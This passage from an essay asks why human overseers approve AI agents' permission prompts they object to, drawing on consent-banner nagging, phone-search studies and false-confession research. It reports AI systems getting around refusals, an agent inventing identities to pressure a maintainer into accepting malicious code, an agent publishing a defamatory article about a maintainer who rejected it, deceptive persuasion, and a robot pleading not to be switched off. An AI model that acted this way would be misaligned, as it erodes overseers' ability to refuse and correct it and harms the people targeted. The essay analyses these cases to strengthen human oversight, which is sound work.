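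Smaller studies also show that consent depends on how easy it is to refuse. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent notices on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal requirements based on European law. It also tested eight common designs on 40 people. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and showing more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

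In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) asked 150 university students in two countries about their cookie choices after they had made them. Students who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than the control group, remembered their choice less accurately, and regretted it more often. Researchers could ask overseers the same questions about permission prompts they have approved.

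These experiments varied the design of the request, and none measured what happens when a site asks the same person again after a refusal. They show that people often answer to get rid of the request, but not how many times people refuse before they give in. Surveys of websites have a similar gap. *Cookiescanner*, a 2023 paper on detecting consent notices, lists nagging as one of five strategies behind manipulative designs, or dark patterns. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a manual inspection that found dark patterns in 297 of 300 notices on news sites. Inspecting a notice once can reveal a hidden refuse button, but it can't show whether the site asks again a week after a refusal.

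### Repeated login prompts

Attackers can exploit repetition. Many organisations confirm a login by sending a prompt to the employee's phone. Someone who has stolen an employee's password can trigger one prompt after another until the employee approves one by mistake or to make the prompts stop.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advises organisations that rely on such prompts, and can't yet adopt a login method that resists phishing, to require number matching. The login screen displays a number, which the employee has to type into the phone app. An employee who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve the login just to end the interruptions. An attacker could still try to trick them into entering the number, which is one reason the agency prefers phishing-resistant methods.

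Number matching wouldn't work nearly as well for permission prompts. It relies on the real user being able to see a number that an attacker's victim can't. An agent's overseer started the session and would see both the request and the number. Typing the number would make approval slower than refusal, which might discourage some careless approvals, but it wouldn't show that the overseer had read the command.

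### Limits on asking again

Phones and browsers already restrict repeated requests. An iPhone app can normally show the system's prompt for a given permission only once. Since Android 11, an app can't show the prompt again after a user refuses twice. In Chrome, a site can't ask again after a user blocks a permission, and if the user closes the prompt three times without answering, Chrome stops showing it for a while. Users can reverse these decisions in the settings.

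App developers can get around the limit by showing their own request first and opening the operating system's permission prompt only if the user says yes. The user can then refuse the developer's request any number of times without it counting toward the limit.

EU law also limits repetition in some situations. Under Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms need consent to combine a person's data across services. If the person refuses, the platform may repeat the request for the same purpose no more than once within a year. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans manipulative design on online platforms. Under Article 25(3)(b), the European Commission may issue guidelines on repeatedly asking users for a choice they have already made, especially through disruptive pop-ups. That is weaker than a specific ban, and Article 25 doesn't cover practices that EU data protection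 law already governs, including many cookie banners.

#### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that includes rules for cookie banners. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a company that is refused consent under the proposal could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. The firm finds this more convincing than a separate limit on asking people who have already consented, because companies have little reason to ask someone whose consent is still valid. Without a limit, consent tends to last longer than a refusal, because companies can keep asking people who refused.

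The Commission also wanted people to be able to set their preference once, for instance in their browser, and have websites respect it. PPC Land reported that member states had dropped this idea from their draft by June 2026 but kept the six-month wait. On 21 October, they announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) that they had agreed their negotiating position. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that sites would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Rudl (2026) adds in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the wait would also apply after a yes, and that Germany had argued for three months with exceptions.

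None of this is law yet. Talks between the EU institutions can start only once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

Under the simple model, how long a site waits before asking again makes a large difference. Suppose someone visits a site every day, refuses its first request and has a 1% chance of accepting each later one.

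| Limit after a refusal | Further requests within a year | Chance of at least one yes |
|---|---|---|
| None, with one request a day | 365 | 97% |
| Four months | 3 | 3% |
| Six months | 2 | 2% |
| One repeat a year | 1 | 1% |

Cutting a site's requests from 365 a year to three matters far more than whether the waiting period is four months or six. But the limit applies to each site separately, so a person who regularly visits 100 sites and refuses them all could still face 300 further requests a year. The waiting period would therefore reduce consent fatigue much less than it would reduce pressure from any one site. The browser setting would have reduced both if websites obeyed it. Utz and colleagues note that websites failed to respect an earlier browser signal, Do Not Track.

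Companies have a case against limits on asking again. In a letter, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) objected that the Commission's proposals would severely restrict how media services ask users for consent, making it harder to engage with them and offer new services. A waiting period also delays consent from people who have changed their minds. This would be less of a problem if people could easily find the setting and change their answer themselves, because the limit applies only to the company's requests.

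### Refusing an action or a whole approach

A calendar limit makes little sense for a coding agent, which may finish its task within an hour. The natural equivalent would be to stop the agent from repeating a refused request until the task ends or something relevant changes. It is hard to decide, though, what counts as the same request.

Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of old data and the overseer refuses. The agent then asks to run a clean-up script that deletes the folder. After another refusal, it asks to change a setting so that the system removes old files overnight. All three requests would delete the same data, but a filter that compares commands would treat each one as new, so the overseer has to recognise the connection each time. If they have a 70% chance of catching each version and their answers are independent, they will refuse all three only 34% of the time.

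Osborne Clarke similarly points out that it isn't clear how authorities will interpret "the same purpose" in the cookie proposal. The problem is harder with agents, because they often respond to a refusal with a different request. Salerno and colleagues explain that agents are designed to look for alternative routes after a refusal. The developer whose agent stopped asking and carried on by another route was using a mode in which it was supposed to ask, and said it "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do."

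An overseer who refuses a request often wants the agent to find another way to do the job. For example, someone who refuses a command because it needs administrator rights may be happy for the agent to do the same job without them. But someone who refuses because the job would delete customer records wants the agent to abandon it. Both press the same "deny" button, so the agent can't tell from the answer alone which they meant.

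Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people refuse either a single action or a whole solution path. In their example, a user can forbid an agent to read a password file or forbid it to do anything that requires the password. The second instruction still applies if the agent finds the password elsewhere.

Explaining a refusal takes longer at first, but it can save time overall if it prevents further requests. Suppose an unexplained refusal takes 30 seconds and the request returns in some form with probability 0.9. The overseer then spends an average of 300 seconds in total. If an explained refusal takes 90 seconds but lowers that probability to 0.3, the average falls to 90 ÷ 0.7, or about 129 seconds. With these numbers, explaining saves time as long as it brings the chance of another request below 0.7, but an overseer whose explanations make no difference will soon stop writing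 them.

Refusing a whole approach can also forbid too much. If the agent interprets "don't touch customer data" broadly, it may stop running harmless tests that read a sample of it, and the overseer will have to step in again to allow them. With a narrow interpretation, the agent may find a route that technically complies. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed couldn't tell what instructions an agent's sub-agents (helpers it starts for parts of a task) were following. Such an overseer can't easily check whether a refusal has reached all of them.

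Some repeated requests deserve a fresh answer. An agent that was refused permission to delete a folder may have since made a backup, or found that the folder contains only temporary files. A second request would be easier to judge if it showed the earlier refusal and what had changed since, because the overseer could then see whether the agent had new evidence or was only repeating itself. The agent might still describe a trivial change as important, so it would also help to limit the number of attempts, as some automated reviewers do when they stop an agent after too many denials.

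## The discomfort of saying no

Refusing a request can be unpleasant even if nobody will ask again, and saying yes avoids that discomfort. A refusal may suggest that the request was improper or that the person making it can't be trusted. It also usually calls for a reason, which the other person can then dispute.

Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) point out in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer* that someone who faces a request in person also has to find a polite way to refuse on the spot. They add that people who give in reluctantly may regret it, resent the asker or back out later. Backing out later is little help to an overseer, because a folder the AI has deleted may be gone for good.

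Discomfort adds to *r*, what the overseer loses by refusing, in the earlier condition for refusing, *q* × *L* > *r*. The overseer in that example expected to lose 12 minutes by approving a risky clean-up command, so they should refuse if refusing takes one click. But an overseer who would give up 15 minutes to avoid an awkward exchange will approve the command.

### Handing over an unlocked phone

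Roseanna Sommers, a legal scholar, and Vanessa Bohns, who studies how people respond to requests, measured this difficulty for a 2019 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. They asked participants to unlock their phones for a search, which most people would rather not do. EFF, a digital rights group that wants to restrict such searches by police, reports that in two groups of about 100 people each, 97% and 90% agreed.

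Other participants only imagined the request and predicted whether a reasonable person would agree. Most expected a refusal (86% in one group and 88% in the other).

Schlund and colleagues report that participants in the earlier phone studies overwhelmingly complied, even though they said they would have preferred not to.

The predictions don't directly show how many refusals people expected. Someone who expects 60% of people to refuse and someone who expects 99% to may both answer that a reasonable person would refuse. A follow-up in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) also collected percentages. *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent* (Greco, 2024) reports that people who had only imagined the request guessed on average that 44% would comply, but 95% did.

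Nearly all the people who faced the request complied, yet they guessed that only 67% of the others would.

In two of the follow-up's three studies, a research assistant asked to take people's unlocked phones away and look at their web search history. In the third, the request was to search a bag. People in one of the studies were offered a bonus for accurate guesses, but they still guessed too low. Bohns had expected the phone request to fail, but two weeks passed before anyone refused.

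A manager who reads a log after an accident may think any sensible developer would have refused. That manager is in much the same position as the people who only imagined the request, and so is a designer who assumes overseers will refuse whatever they dislike.

Discomfort probably explains only part of the high compliance. People who faced the request reported acting more mindlessly than the others had predicted, so some may have complied before they thought of refusing. Participants could also reasonably assume that a university wouldn't let its researchers misuse a phone, so agreeing could be sensible even for someone who disliked the request.

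Fear of punishment is a less likely explanation, because the researchers had no power comparable to that of the police. According to EFF, about 85% of white drivers and 88% of minority drivers in Illinois agreed to searches during traffic stops from 2015 to 2018. Those drivers had reason to fear a longer stop or a ticket. Laboratory participants complied at least as often without such threats, though the people and the requests were different. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Roseanna Sommers on Consent, Privacy, and the Psychology of Compliance*, Sommers and Bohns criticise courts for looking mainly for obvious coercion, such as drawn weapons, when a polite request is often enough to make people comply.

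### Telling people that they may refuse

Telling people that they can say no, as EFF wants police to be required to do, may not make refusing easier. In the earlier phone studies, participants who were told that they could refuse without penalty felt no freer to decline. Schlund and colleagues also cite research in which reminding people of their freedom to refuse tended to increase compliance. They suspect that such reminders address the wrong worry, since people may believe that nobody will punish them for refusing and still fear giving offence.

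Schlund and colleagues therefore compared telling people that they could refuse with telling them how. An experimenter asked 174 students for their unlocked phones. About half of the students heard, "If you'd like to refuse, you may do so." The others heard that they could refuse by saying, "I'd rather not." Both groups were told that refusing wouldn't affect their payment or their place in the study. Of the students given the phrase "I'd rather not," 70% handed over their phones, compared with 80% of the rest. In a second experiment, with 323 people and slightly different wording, the figures were 78% and 83%.

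Either difference could be due to chance. Combining the two experiments gives a difference of about seven percentage points, with a margin of error of about the same size. The phrase had a clearer effect on how free people felt to refuse, raising the average on a seven-point scale by about half a point in the first experiment and a third of a point in the second.

Overseers don't have to find the words to refuse a permission prompt, because they can just press "deny". Reminding them that they may do so would probably add little. Some of the difficulty returns if the agent asks why, since the overseer then has to give a reason. Making refusal easy also has a limited effect. In both main experiments, at least 70% of participants gave up their phones even when they had words for refusing and a promise that refusing would do them no harm.

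### Whether it is uncomfortable to refuse a machine

People who refused in the phone experiments had to do so in person. Three studies in *The Role of the Face Itself in the Face Effect* indicate that people comply in person partly because they anticipate the asker's facial reaction. The effect was weaker when the asker had an inexpressive face. A permission prompt has no face, so refusing one should be easier unless the agent seems like a person in some other way.

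#### A robot that objects to being switched off

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested how people respond when a machine protests. Eighty-five people, nearly all of them students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

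The robot responded to 43 of the participants with "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared. Thirteen of them left the robot on, compared with only one of the other 42.

People who switched the robot off waited an average of 10 seconds after a plea, compared with 4.7 seconds when it was silent. They waited longest, an average of 14.4 seconds, if the robot had been businesslike beforehand instead of chatty. But waiting times varied widely, so a few very slow people may have raised that average considerably. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional plea clashed with people's impression of a businesslike machine. The same might happen with a coding agent that suddenly begged its overseer to reconsider.

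Not all 13 people who left the robot on did so out of discomfort. One felt sorry for it and another didn't want to act against its will, but others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of pressing the wrong thing. Leaving the robot on also had no bad consequences for them. An overseer who gives in to an agent may lose files, so a smaller share of overseers could give in.

People also override a machine's protests when a human in charge wants them to. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, who repeated one of Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience with a robot as the victim. In the version that Bartneck's team copied, Milgram instructed people to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 40% went to the maximum. Everyone went to the maximum with the robot, although they felt compassion for it and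 were uncomfortable. An overseer at work may therefore find it much harder to disappoint a manager waiting for the result than to disappoint the agent.

A machine can provoke a social reaction without speaking. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes beside an industrial robotic arm that leaned and turned as if it were interested, then switch it off. Most described the arm as if it had died when its motors cut out, but said it had gone to sleep when it first folded slowly inward. The study measured how people interpreted the shutdown, and didn't test whether the experience would have stopped them from switching the arm off.

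Such reactions also depend on the person. Oberlender and Erel cite a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues in which people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to comply with a robot's request to stay on. If the same is true of agents, the overseers who like their agent most may find it hardest to refuse its requests.

#### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, provide evidence about how language models respond when someone tries to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six popular apps and say goodbye after a few exchanges. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion replied with emotional pressure, such as "You're leaving already?" or a hint that it had something more to tell.

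In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity explained the effect, but enjoyment did not. Some people apparently stayed to object rather than giving in out of guilt. The replies also made people more likely to say they would abandon the app.

Most people leave a chatbot without saying goodbye, which suggests they don't treat leaving as a social occasion. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other collections. In the longest conversations, the share exceeded half. This gives some reason to expect that people feel more uncomfortable refusing an agent they have talked to all day than one that shows an occasional prompt.

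Users can also set boundaries with a chatbot, even when they feel that it is pushing the conversation along. Participants did so in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of 22 people who talked with a chatbot called Day. Half of them tested the chatbot, for example by inventing an absurd story to see whether it would notice.

These studies suggest that refusing an ordinary permission prompt causes little social discomfort, because the prompt doesn't plead, express disappointment or ask for a reason. Discomfort therefore seems unlikely to explain why Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they did. It should matter more when an agent argues in conversation, or when refusing the agent means disappointing a colleague.

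### Pressure and persuasion

An overseer who approves an action after arguing with an agent may have given in or may have heard a good reason. In the condition *q* × *L* > *r*, persuasion lowers *q*, the overseer's estimate of the chance that the action is harmful, while pressure raises *r* without changing *q*.

Suppose refusing the clean-up command takes one minute, while approving it carries a 10% chance of harm and an expected loss of 12 minutes. The overseer refuses. If the agent then shows that a recent backup exists, the chance of harm might fall to 0.5% and the expected loss to 36 seconds, which gives the overseer good reason to agree to the action. If the agent instead disputes the refusal for 15 minutes, approving would also lose less time than refusing, but the overseer still thinks there is a 10% chance of harm and would be approving an action they don't agree to.

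A false claim that files are backed up lowers *q* as much as a true one. The overseer then approves the deletion believing that a copy exists when it doesn't. Making refusal easier won't help, because the overseer doesn't want to refuse and instead needs a way to check the claim.

Language models can persuade people of false things. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people answered quiz questions while either a model or a human paid for succeeding tried to influence their answers. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which far more capable models have since replaced. It was more persuasive than the humans whether it argued honestly or deceptively, but people complied with it less over repeated interactions, once they had seen that it was unreliable.

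Persuasion should produce this decline, because it depends on belief and people had learned to doubt the model. Pressure can still work on someone who no longer believes anything the agent says. An experimenter could distinguish the two by letting overseers privately withdraw their approval before the action runs, with no reply from the agent. People who had found the agent's reasons convincing should mostly keep their approval in place, while many who had only wanted to end the argument should withdraw it.

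### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, turned a similar question into a game in 2002. Some people thought developers could make a dangerous AI harmless by sealing it in a computer and letting it communicate only by text. Yudkowsky argued that an AI far more intelligent than people would persuade someone to let it out. People usually answered that a human gatekeeper could always say no.

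Yudkowsky played the AI in a private chat, and someone who held the opposing view played the gatekeeper. He played the first game against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and the second against David McFadzean that July. He promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they held out. The only rules agreed in advance were that the conversation would last at least two hours and that neither side would reveal what they had said. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

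After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set of rules. The gatekeeper may be illogical, step out of character or refuse to be convinced, but has to keep talking until the time is up. The player acting as the AI can't offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count, because the gatekeeper has to decide voluntarily to let it out.

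The minimum time makes the game resemble a permission prompt that won't go away. For the first two hours, a gatekeeper can end the conversation only by releasing the AI or persuading the other player to concede, whereas a real overseer can usually close the window.

But a wish to end the conversation doesn't fully explain the second game. Yudkowsky reported in a July 2002 message that it lasted about four hours. McFadzean could apparently have stopped after two hours and won, but kept going, perhaps out of interest, politeness or a growing suspicion that the AI's case was right.

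*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* describes a similar experience from a much later game. The gatekeeper had been certain of winning, but gave in after about four hours and felt as if they had "run a social marathon". The opponent was a housemate who knew them well, and no money was at stake. The description fits exhaustion, but it would also fit a long and honest change of mind.

#### What secret transcripts can show

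If the players reported the results truthfully, some people in these games who felt sure they would refuse agreed in the end. That disproves the claim that nobody could persuade a forewarned gatekeeper. The result also resembles those of the phone experiments, in which people badly underestimated how often others would comply.

Without transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers were persuaded or worn down. They also can't check whether a player broke the rules, or whether a gatekeeper gave in to make other people take the danger more seriously, as commenters on the later game suggested. Several commenters also pointed out that a gatekeeper knows that nothing terrible will happen if the AI gets out, which makes it easier to say yes.

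The published results don't provide a success rate, and Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". One commenter who had won as gatekeeper wondered how many others hadn't bothered to report such a predictable result. Yudkowsky also accepted only opponents who said they couldn't imagine losing, and such people may be unusually overconfident.

The players keep the winning argument secret because anyone who read it could say that it wouldn't have worked on them, and nobody could prove otherwise. The later gatekeeper added that the conversation would have been different if the players had expected to publish it. One commenter proposed a compromise in which a trusted third party reads the log and answers a few questions, such as whether the person playing the AI offered a real bribe. That reader could also report whether the gatekeeper still thought release was a mistake when they agreed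 to it, which would be better evidence of whether they were pressured or persuaded than another win or loss.

### Agents that pressed human reviewers

In 2026, AI agents put pressure on the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may use and propose changes to. Maintainers decide which changes to accept, much as someone overseeing an AI agent decides which actions to allow.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent that tried to add malicious code to a public project during a test of its hacking abilities. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm but warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

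The behaviour was rare, and the conditions were unusual. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

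Because of the false identities, a reviewer may believe that several people are waiting for an answer, and so feel as awkward refusing a machine as they would refusing people. Evidence that overseers find it easy to refuse a plain prompt would then be little reassurance.

The other agent, MJ Rathbun, attacked a maintainer who refused its code change. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting library matplotlib, describes the incident in a post reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The project required every code change to involve a human who understood it. After Shambaugh closed the agent's change, it published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, based partly on invented details. It later apologised.

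Shambaugh didn't accept the code, but thought the same attack would already work on the right person. An attack like this makes refusing more unpleasant without giving the reviewer any new information about whether the code is good.

The agent may not have acted alone. Its anonymous operator later said that they hadn't ordered the article or read it beforehand, and that they usually told the agent to answer comments on its own. The file that defined the agent's personality included the instruction "Don't stand down." In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

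Both maintainers refused, but two cases can't show how often reviewers resist. A reviewer who gives in is much less likely to publish an account of it, and may never learn that the other party was an agent. Maintainers can also refuse more easily than most overseers, because their own work usually doesn't stop when they reject a stranger's code. Even so, a volunteer who has read about the attack on Shambaugh may hesitate to reject the next agent's code, even if that agent wouldn't have objected.

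## Saying yes to get out of the situation

Some innocent people confess to serious crimes because confessing ends the interrogation immediately, while the trial and prison sentence come later. An overseer who approves an action they object to, just to be done with the request, makes a similar trade on a far smaller scale.

### Confessing to end the questioning

In 1985, the psychologists Kassin and Wrightsman sorted false confessions by their cause, and researchers still use their scheme. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, which updates an earlier scientific review. A voluntary false confession comes without police pressure, often from someone protecting the real culprit. In an internalised false confession, the suspect comes to believe that they may be guilty. In 1973, Peter Reilly, an 18-year-old who had found his mother beaten to death,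 came to believe this after hours of questioning and after police told him that he had failed an infallible lie detector test.

In a compliant false confession, someone who knows they are innocent confesses anyway to escape the interrogation, avoid a harsh punishment or gain a reward. The reward can be as small as sleep, a phone call or permission to go home. In the Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers confessed after long interrogations, each expecting the police to release him afterward. They retracted their confessions immediately, but courts convicted them and took 13 years to clear them.

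A compliant confession resembles the approval of an overseer who reads a permission prompt, sees a problem and gives in, because neither person believes in what they have agreed to. The resemblance is weaker for an overseer who approves without reading, because they haven't formed an opinion of the action. An internalised confession is closer to what happens when an agent talks an overseer out of a well-founded doubt.

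#### How long the interrogations lasted

Drizin and Leo (2004) analysed 125 proven false confessions from the United States. Interrogation length was recorded in only 47 of these cases, and averaged 16.3 hours, including breaks. About a third of the 47 interrogations lasted between 6 and 12 hours, and 39% lasted between 12 and 24. By contrast, in a survey, 631 North American investigators estimated that a typical interrogation takes 1.6 hours.

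The difference is very large, but it doesn't prove that long interrogations cause false confessions, because innocent suspects may hold out longer and so be interrogated for longer. The sample also leaves out people who falsely confessed within an hour and then pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, since few people examine such cases afterwards. Researchers needed experiments to find out whether people give up a later benefit for immediate relief.

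### Admitting misconduct to avoid boring questions

In two experiments, Madon, Guyll and colleagues interviewed students about crimes and unethical acts they might have committed, and attached a consequence to each answer (*Temporal discounting*, 2012). In the first experiment, with 81 students, the immediate consequence was a long set of repetitive questions, and the later one was a meeting with a police officer in several weeks' time to discuss the answers in detail. To avoid the repetitive questions, students changed how often they admitted to misconduct, even though this made the meeting more likely.

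A second experiment, with 143 students, tested whether the students disliked tedious questions more than they disliked police officers. It swapped the timing, so that the officer was available straight after the interview and the repetitive questions would come weeks later. This time the students answered in ways that kept them away from the officer. In Iowa State University's *Iowa State study examines why innocent suspects may confess to a crime* (2011), Madon says that the students' admissions again followed the immediate consequence.

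The experiments show that people adjust their answers to get immediate relief, but they don't show how often innocent people confess, because many of the students had probably done some of the things they admitted. The later consequence was also only a conversation, and people might resist more if they faced prison.

For AI oversight, though, the mild set-up is useful. The students weren't under arrest, and the only unpleasant part of the first experiment was boredom. Some answers led to more questions, much as refusing a permission prompt can lead to more prompts.

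#### Expecting a long interview

In follow-up experiments, people gave the later consequence even less weight as an interview went on. *Just as I Expected* (Normile and Scherr, 2026) found that merely expecting a long interview had a similar effect. An overseer who expects an agent to keep asking may therefore approve its first request, even if the agent would have accepted a refusal.

Other people may not recognise that pressure afterwards. Normile and Scherr had 253 online participants read about a man who had confessed to murder. Some read that he was interrogated for an hour and a half but believed he couldn't leave until he confessed, while others read that he was interrogated for six hours. Participants thought he was more likely to be guilty if he had only expected a long interrogation than if he had been through one. A manager who finds one prompt and one quick approval in a log could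 likewise miss that the overseer was trying to avoid an argument.

### How delay and doubt shrink a loss

Psychologists call the habit of giving less weight to later outcomes temporal discounting. A common formula for it, known as hyperbolic discounting, is

*V* = *A* ÷ (1 + *kt*),

where *A* is the size of the outcome, *t* the delay, *k* how steeply the person discounts, and *V* the weight that the outcome has in their decision now.

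Suppose refusing an agent's request means ten minutes of argument. Approving it avoids the argument but carries a 10% chance of a five-hour repair 30 days later. The expected loss is 30 minutes, so an overseer who didn't discount the future would refuse. But if the overseer discounts hyperbolically at a rate *k* of 0.1 per day, the loss counts for only 30 ÷ (1 + 0.1 × 30), or 7.5 minutes, and they approve. They would refuse if the repair were less than 20 days away.

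The overseer's choice also depends on when they make it. If they decide 30 days before the request arrives, the argument is 30 days away and the possible repair is 60 days away. The argument then counts for 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5 minutes, and the repair for 30 ÷ 7, or about 4.3 minutes. The overseer would therefore rule the action out in advance, then approve it when the prompt appears. This reversal happens only with formulas like the hyperbolic one. If each day of delay shrank a loss by the same percentage, deciding a month earlier would shrink both figures by the same proportion and leave the choice unchanged.

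People give less weight to a later harm when they doubt it will happen, just as they do when it is far off. For the thesis *How uncertain future consequences exacerbate a propensity among suspects*, Yang (2012) interviewed 209 people about past misconduct. A later consequence influenced their admissions less when it seemed less certain or further away.

A loss that falls mostly on others has the same effect as a delayed one. In this example, an overseer who doesn't discount future losses but would bear only a quarter of the damage also counts it as 7.5 minutes. We can't tell from overseers' behavior alone whether they are short-sighted or indifferent to other people's losses. The distinction matters because showing them the damage sooner would help with short-sightedness, while sharing responsibility for it would help with indifference.

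#### Evidence that complicates the account

If relief drives these decisions, people should give in more readily when the immediate consequence is worse. *To deny or to confess* (Yang, 2016) tested this with 205 participants and found no significant effect of how desirable the immediate outcome was. A second experiment, with 158 participants, found that the desirability of the later outcome mattered.

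So people don't ignore the future, and they may respond more to whether something is about to happen than to how unpleasant it is. The first result could also mean that the versions of the immediate outcome were too similar for participants to care which one they got. If this pattern holds for permission prompts, making refusal slightly less tedious would achieve little, and it could be more effective to make the possible damage clearer.

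### Weak self-control or a comparison of outcomes

The discounting formula describes what people choose but not why. Davis and Leo proposed in 2012 that suspects under interrogation know confessing is a bad idea and resist at first, but the effort of resisting gradually exhausts their self-control. The theory assumes that self-control depends on a limited mental resource, an idea for which large experiments have found little support.

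Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, tested the theory with 154 students in one experiment and 486 in another. The students answered 20 questions about past misconduct under one of three arrangements:

- In the interrogation group, every denial led to 32 repetitive questions, and students believed that admitting a lot would lead to a meeting with a police officer.
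- Each student in the matched group got the same repetitive questions as a partner in the interrogation group, whatever they answered, and heard nothing about a police officer.
- The control group answered only the 20 questions.

Students then worked on anagrams without knowing that they had no solution. The researchers took giving up early as a sign of weakened self-control. Across both experiments, the interrogation group persisted for an average of 8.5 minutes, the matched group for 10.0 and the control group for 10.9.

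The difference between the interrogation and control groups was 0.46 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.37 in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant after Heemskerk and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference in the combined data was. The interrogation and matched groups differed significantly only after the researchers excluded students who had suspected the study's purpose.

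Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because students in the interrogation group may have been irritated, or worried about the police officer, and giving up on an impossible puzzle is hardly a failure of judgement. The second experiment also included a more direct test, in which some students attempted the anagrams before the interview. If worn-out people give in more easily, these students should have admitted to more misconduct under interrogation, but they did not admit to significantly more. Heemskerk and colleagues suspect that the anagrams weren't tiring enough.

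Real interrogations can be far more exhausting. Kassin and colleagues describe an experiment by Frenda and colleagues (2016), who kept some participants awake all night and then asked all participants to sign a false confession that they had crashed a computer. The sleep-deprived participants were more likely to sign. The result supports the claim that exhaustion matters, but losing a night's sleep affects attention and memory as well as self-control.

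*Intertemporal choice reflects value comparison rather than self-control* (2022) suggests a different explanation of why people choose the sooner outcome. They may be comparing two uncertain values rather than fighting an impulse. Participants chose between rewards and said how confident they were in each choice. Consistent with this explanation, they were more confident when a choice matched their own separate valuation of the rewards. When they were less confident, they changed their minds more often, and a technique that encourages patience affected them more.

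Those experiments tested choices about rewards, so they can't rule out that self-control fails when police accuse someone. For most permission prompts, it seems more likely that overseers compare the value of each option, because they answer within seconds and have little to resist. If so, small changes to a prompt would mostly affect overseers who are already unsure. Someone who is certain that ending the conversation matters more than the risk will probably approve anyway.

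### Reforms to interrogation

Kassin and colleagues recommend several changes to how police question suspects. The evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

#### Interviewing without accusation

In an accusatory interrogation, the police assert that the suspect is guilty and reject denials. They may also invent evidence, which American law generally allows with adults, and may play down the crime so that confessing seems harmless. In an information-gathering interview, they build rapport, ask open questions and check the answers against the evidence.

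This reform has the best experimental support. Catlin and colleagues (2023) combined experiments in which researchers knew who was innocent. Compared with information-gathering interviews, false evidence multiplied the odds of a false confession by 4.3, and playing down the offence multiplied them by 4. If 10% of innocent people confessed in an information-gathering interview, multiplying the odds by 4 would raise that to about 31%.

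Results vary between experiments, however. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* describes one in which presenting false evidence had no effect on confession rates. Participants in such experiments are also accused of acts such as cheating on a task, rather than crimes such as murder.

England and Wales introduced a national model for information-gathering interviews in 1992, and later analyses of recordings found that police there used confrontational tactics less often. Those analyses examined only police conduct, so they can't show how many false confessions the change prevented.

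#### Recording everything

About 30 American states now require police to record at least some interrogations. In one field study, 61 investigators questioned people playing suspects, and half knew a camera was running. Those who knew were less likely to play down the crime, and the people playing suspects thought these investigators tried less hard to get a confession.

Recording doesn't appear to stop suspects from talking, which some police had feared it would. When researchers told a random selection of 122 real suspects that a camera was on, none refused to continue, and they confessed as often as those who weren't told. The result removes an objection to recording, but it gives no evidence that knowing about the camera helps suspects resist pressure.

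A recording also preserves what led to the answer. In another study, police reports often left out tactics officers had used. Compared with people who read full transcripts, those who read the reports thought the questioning was less coercive and more often judged innocent suspects guilty. But a full record doesn't protect anyone if the people who watch it miss the pressure. Christopher Tapp spent 20 years in prison for a murder he didn't commit, even though police had recorded the lie detector sessions that led to his confession.

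#### Time limits and a third person

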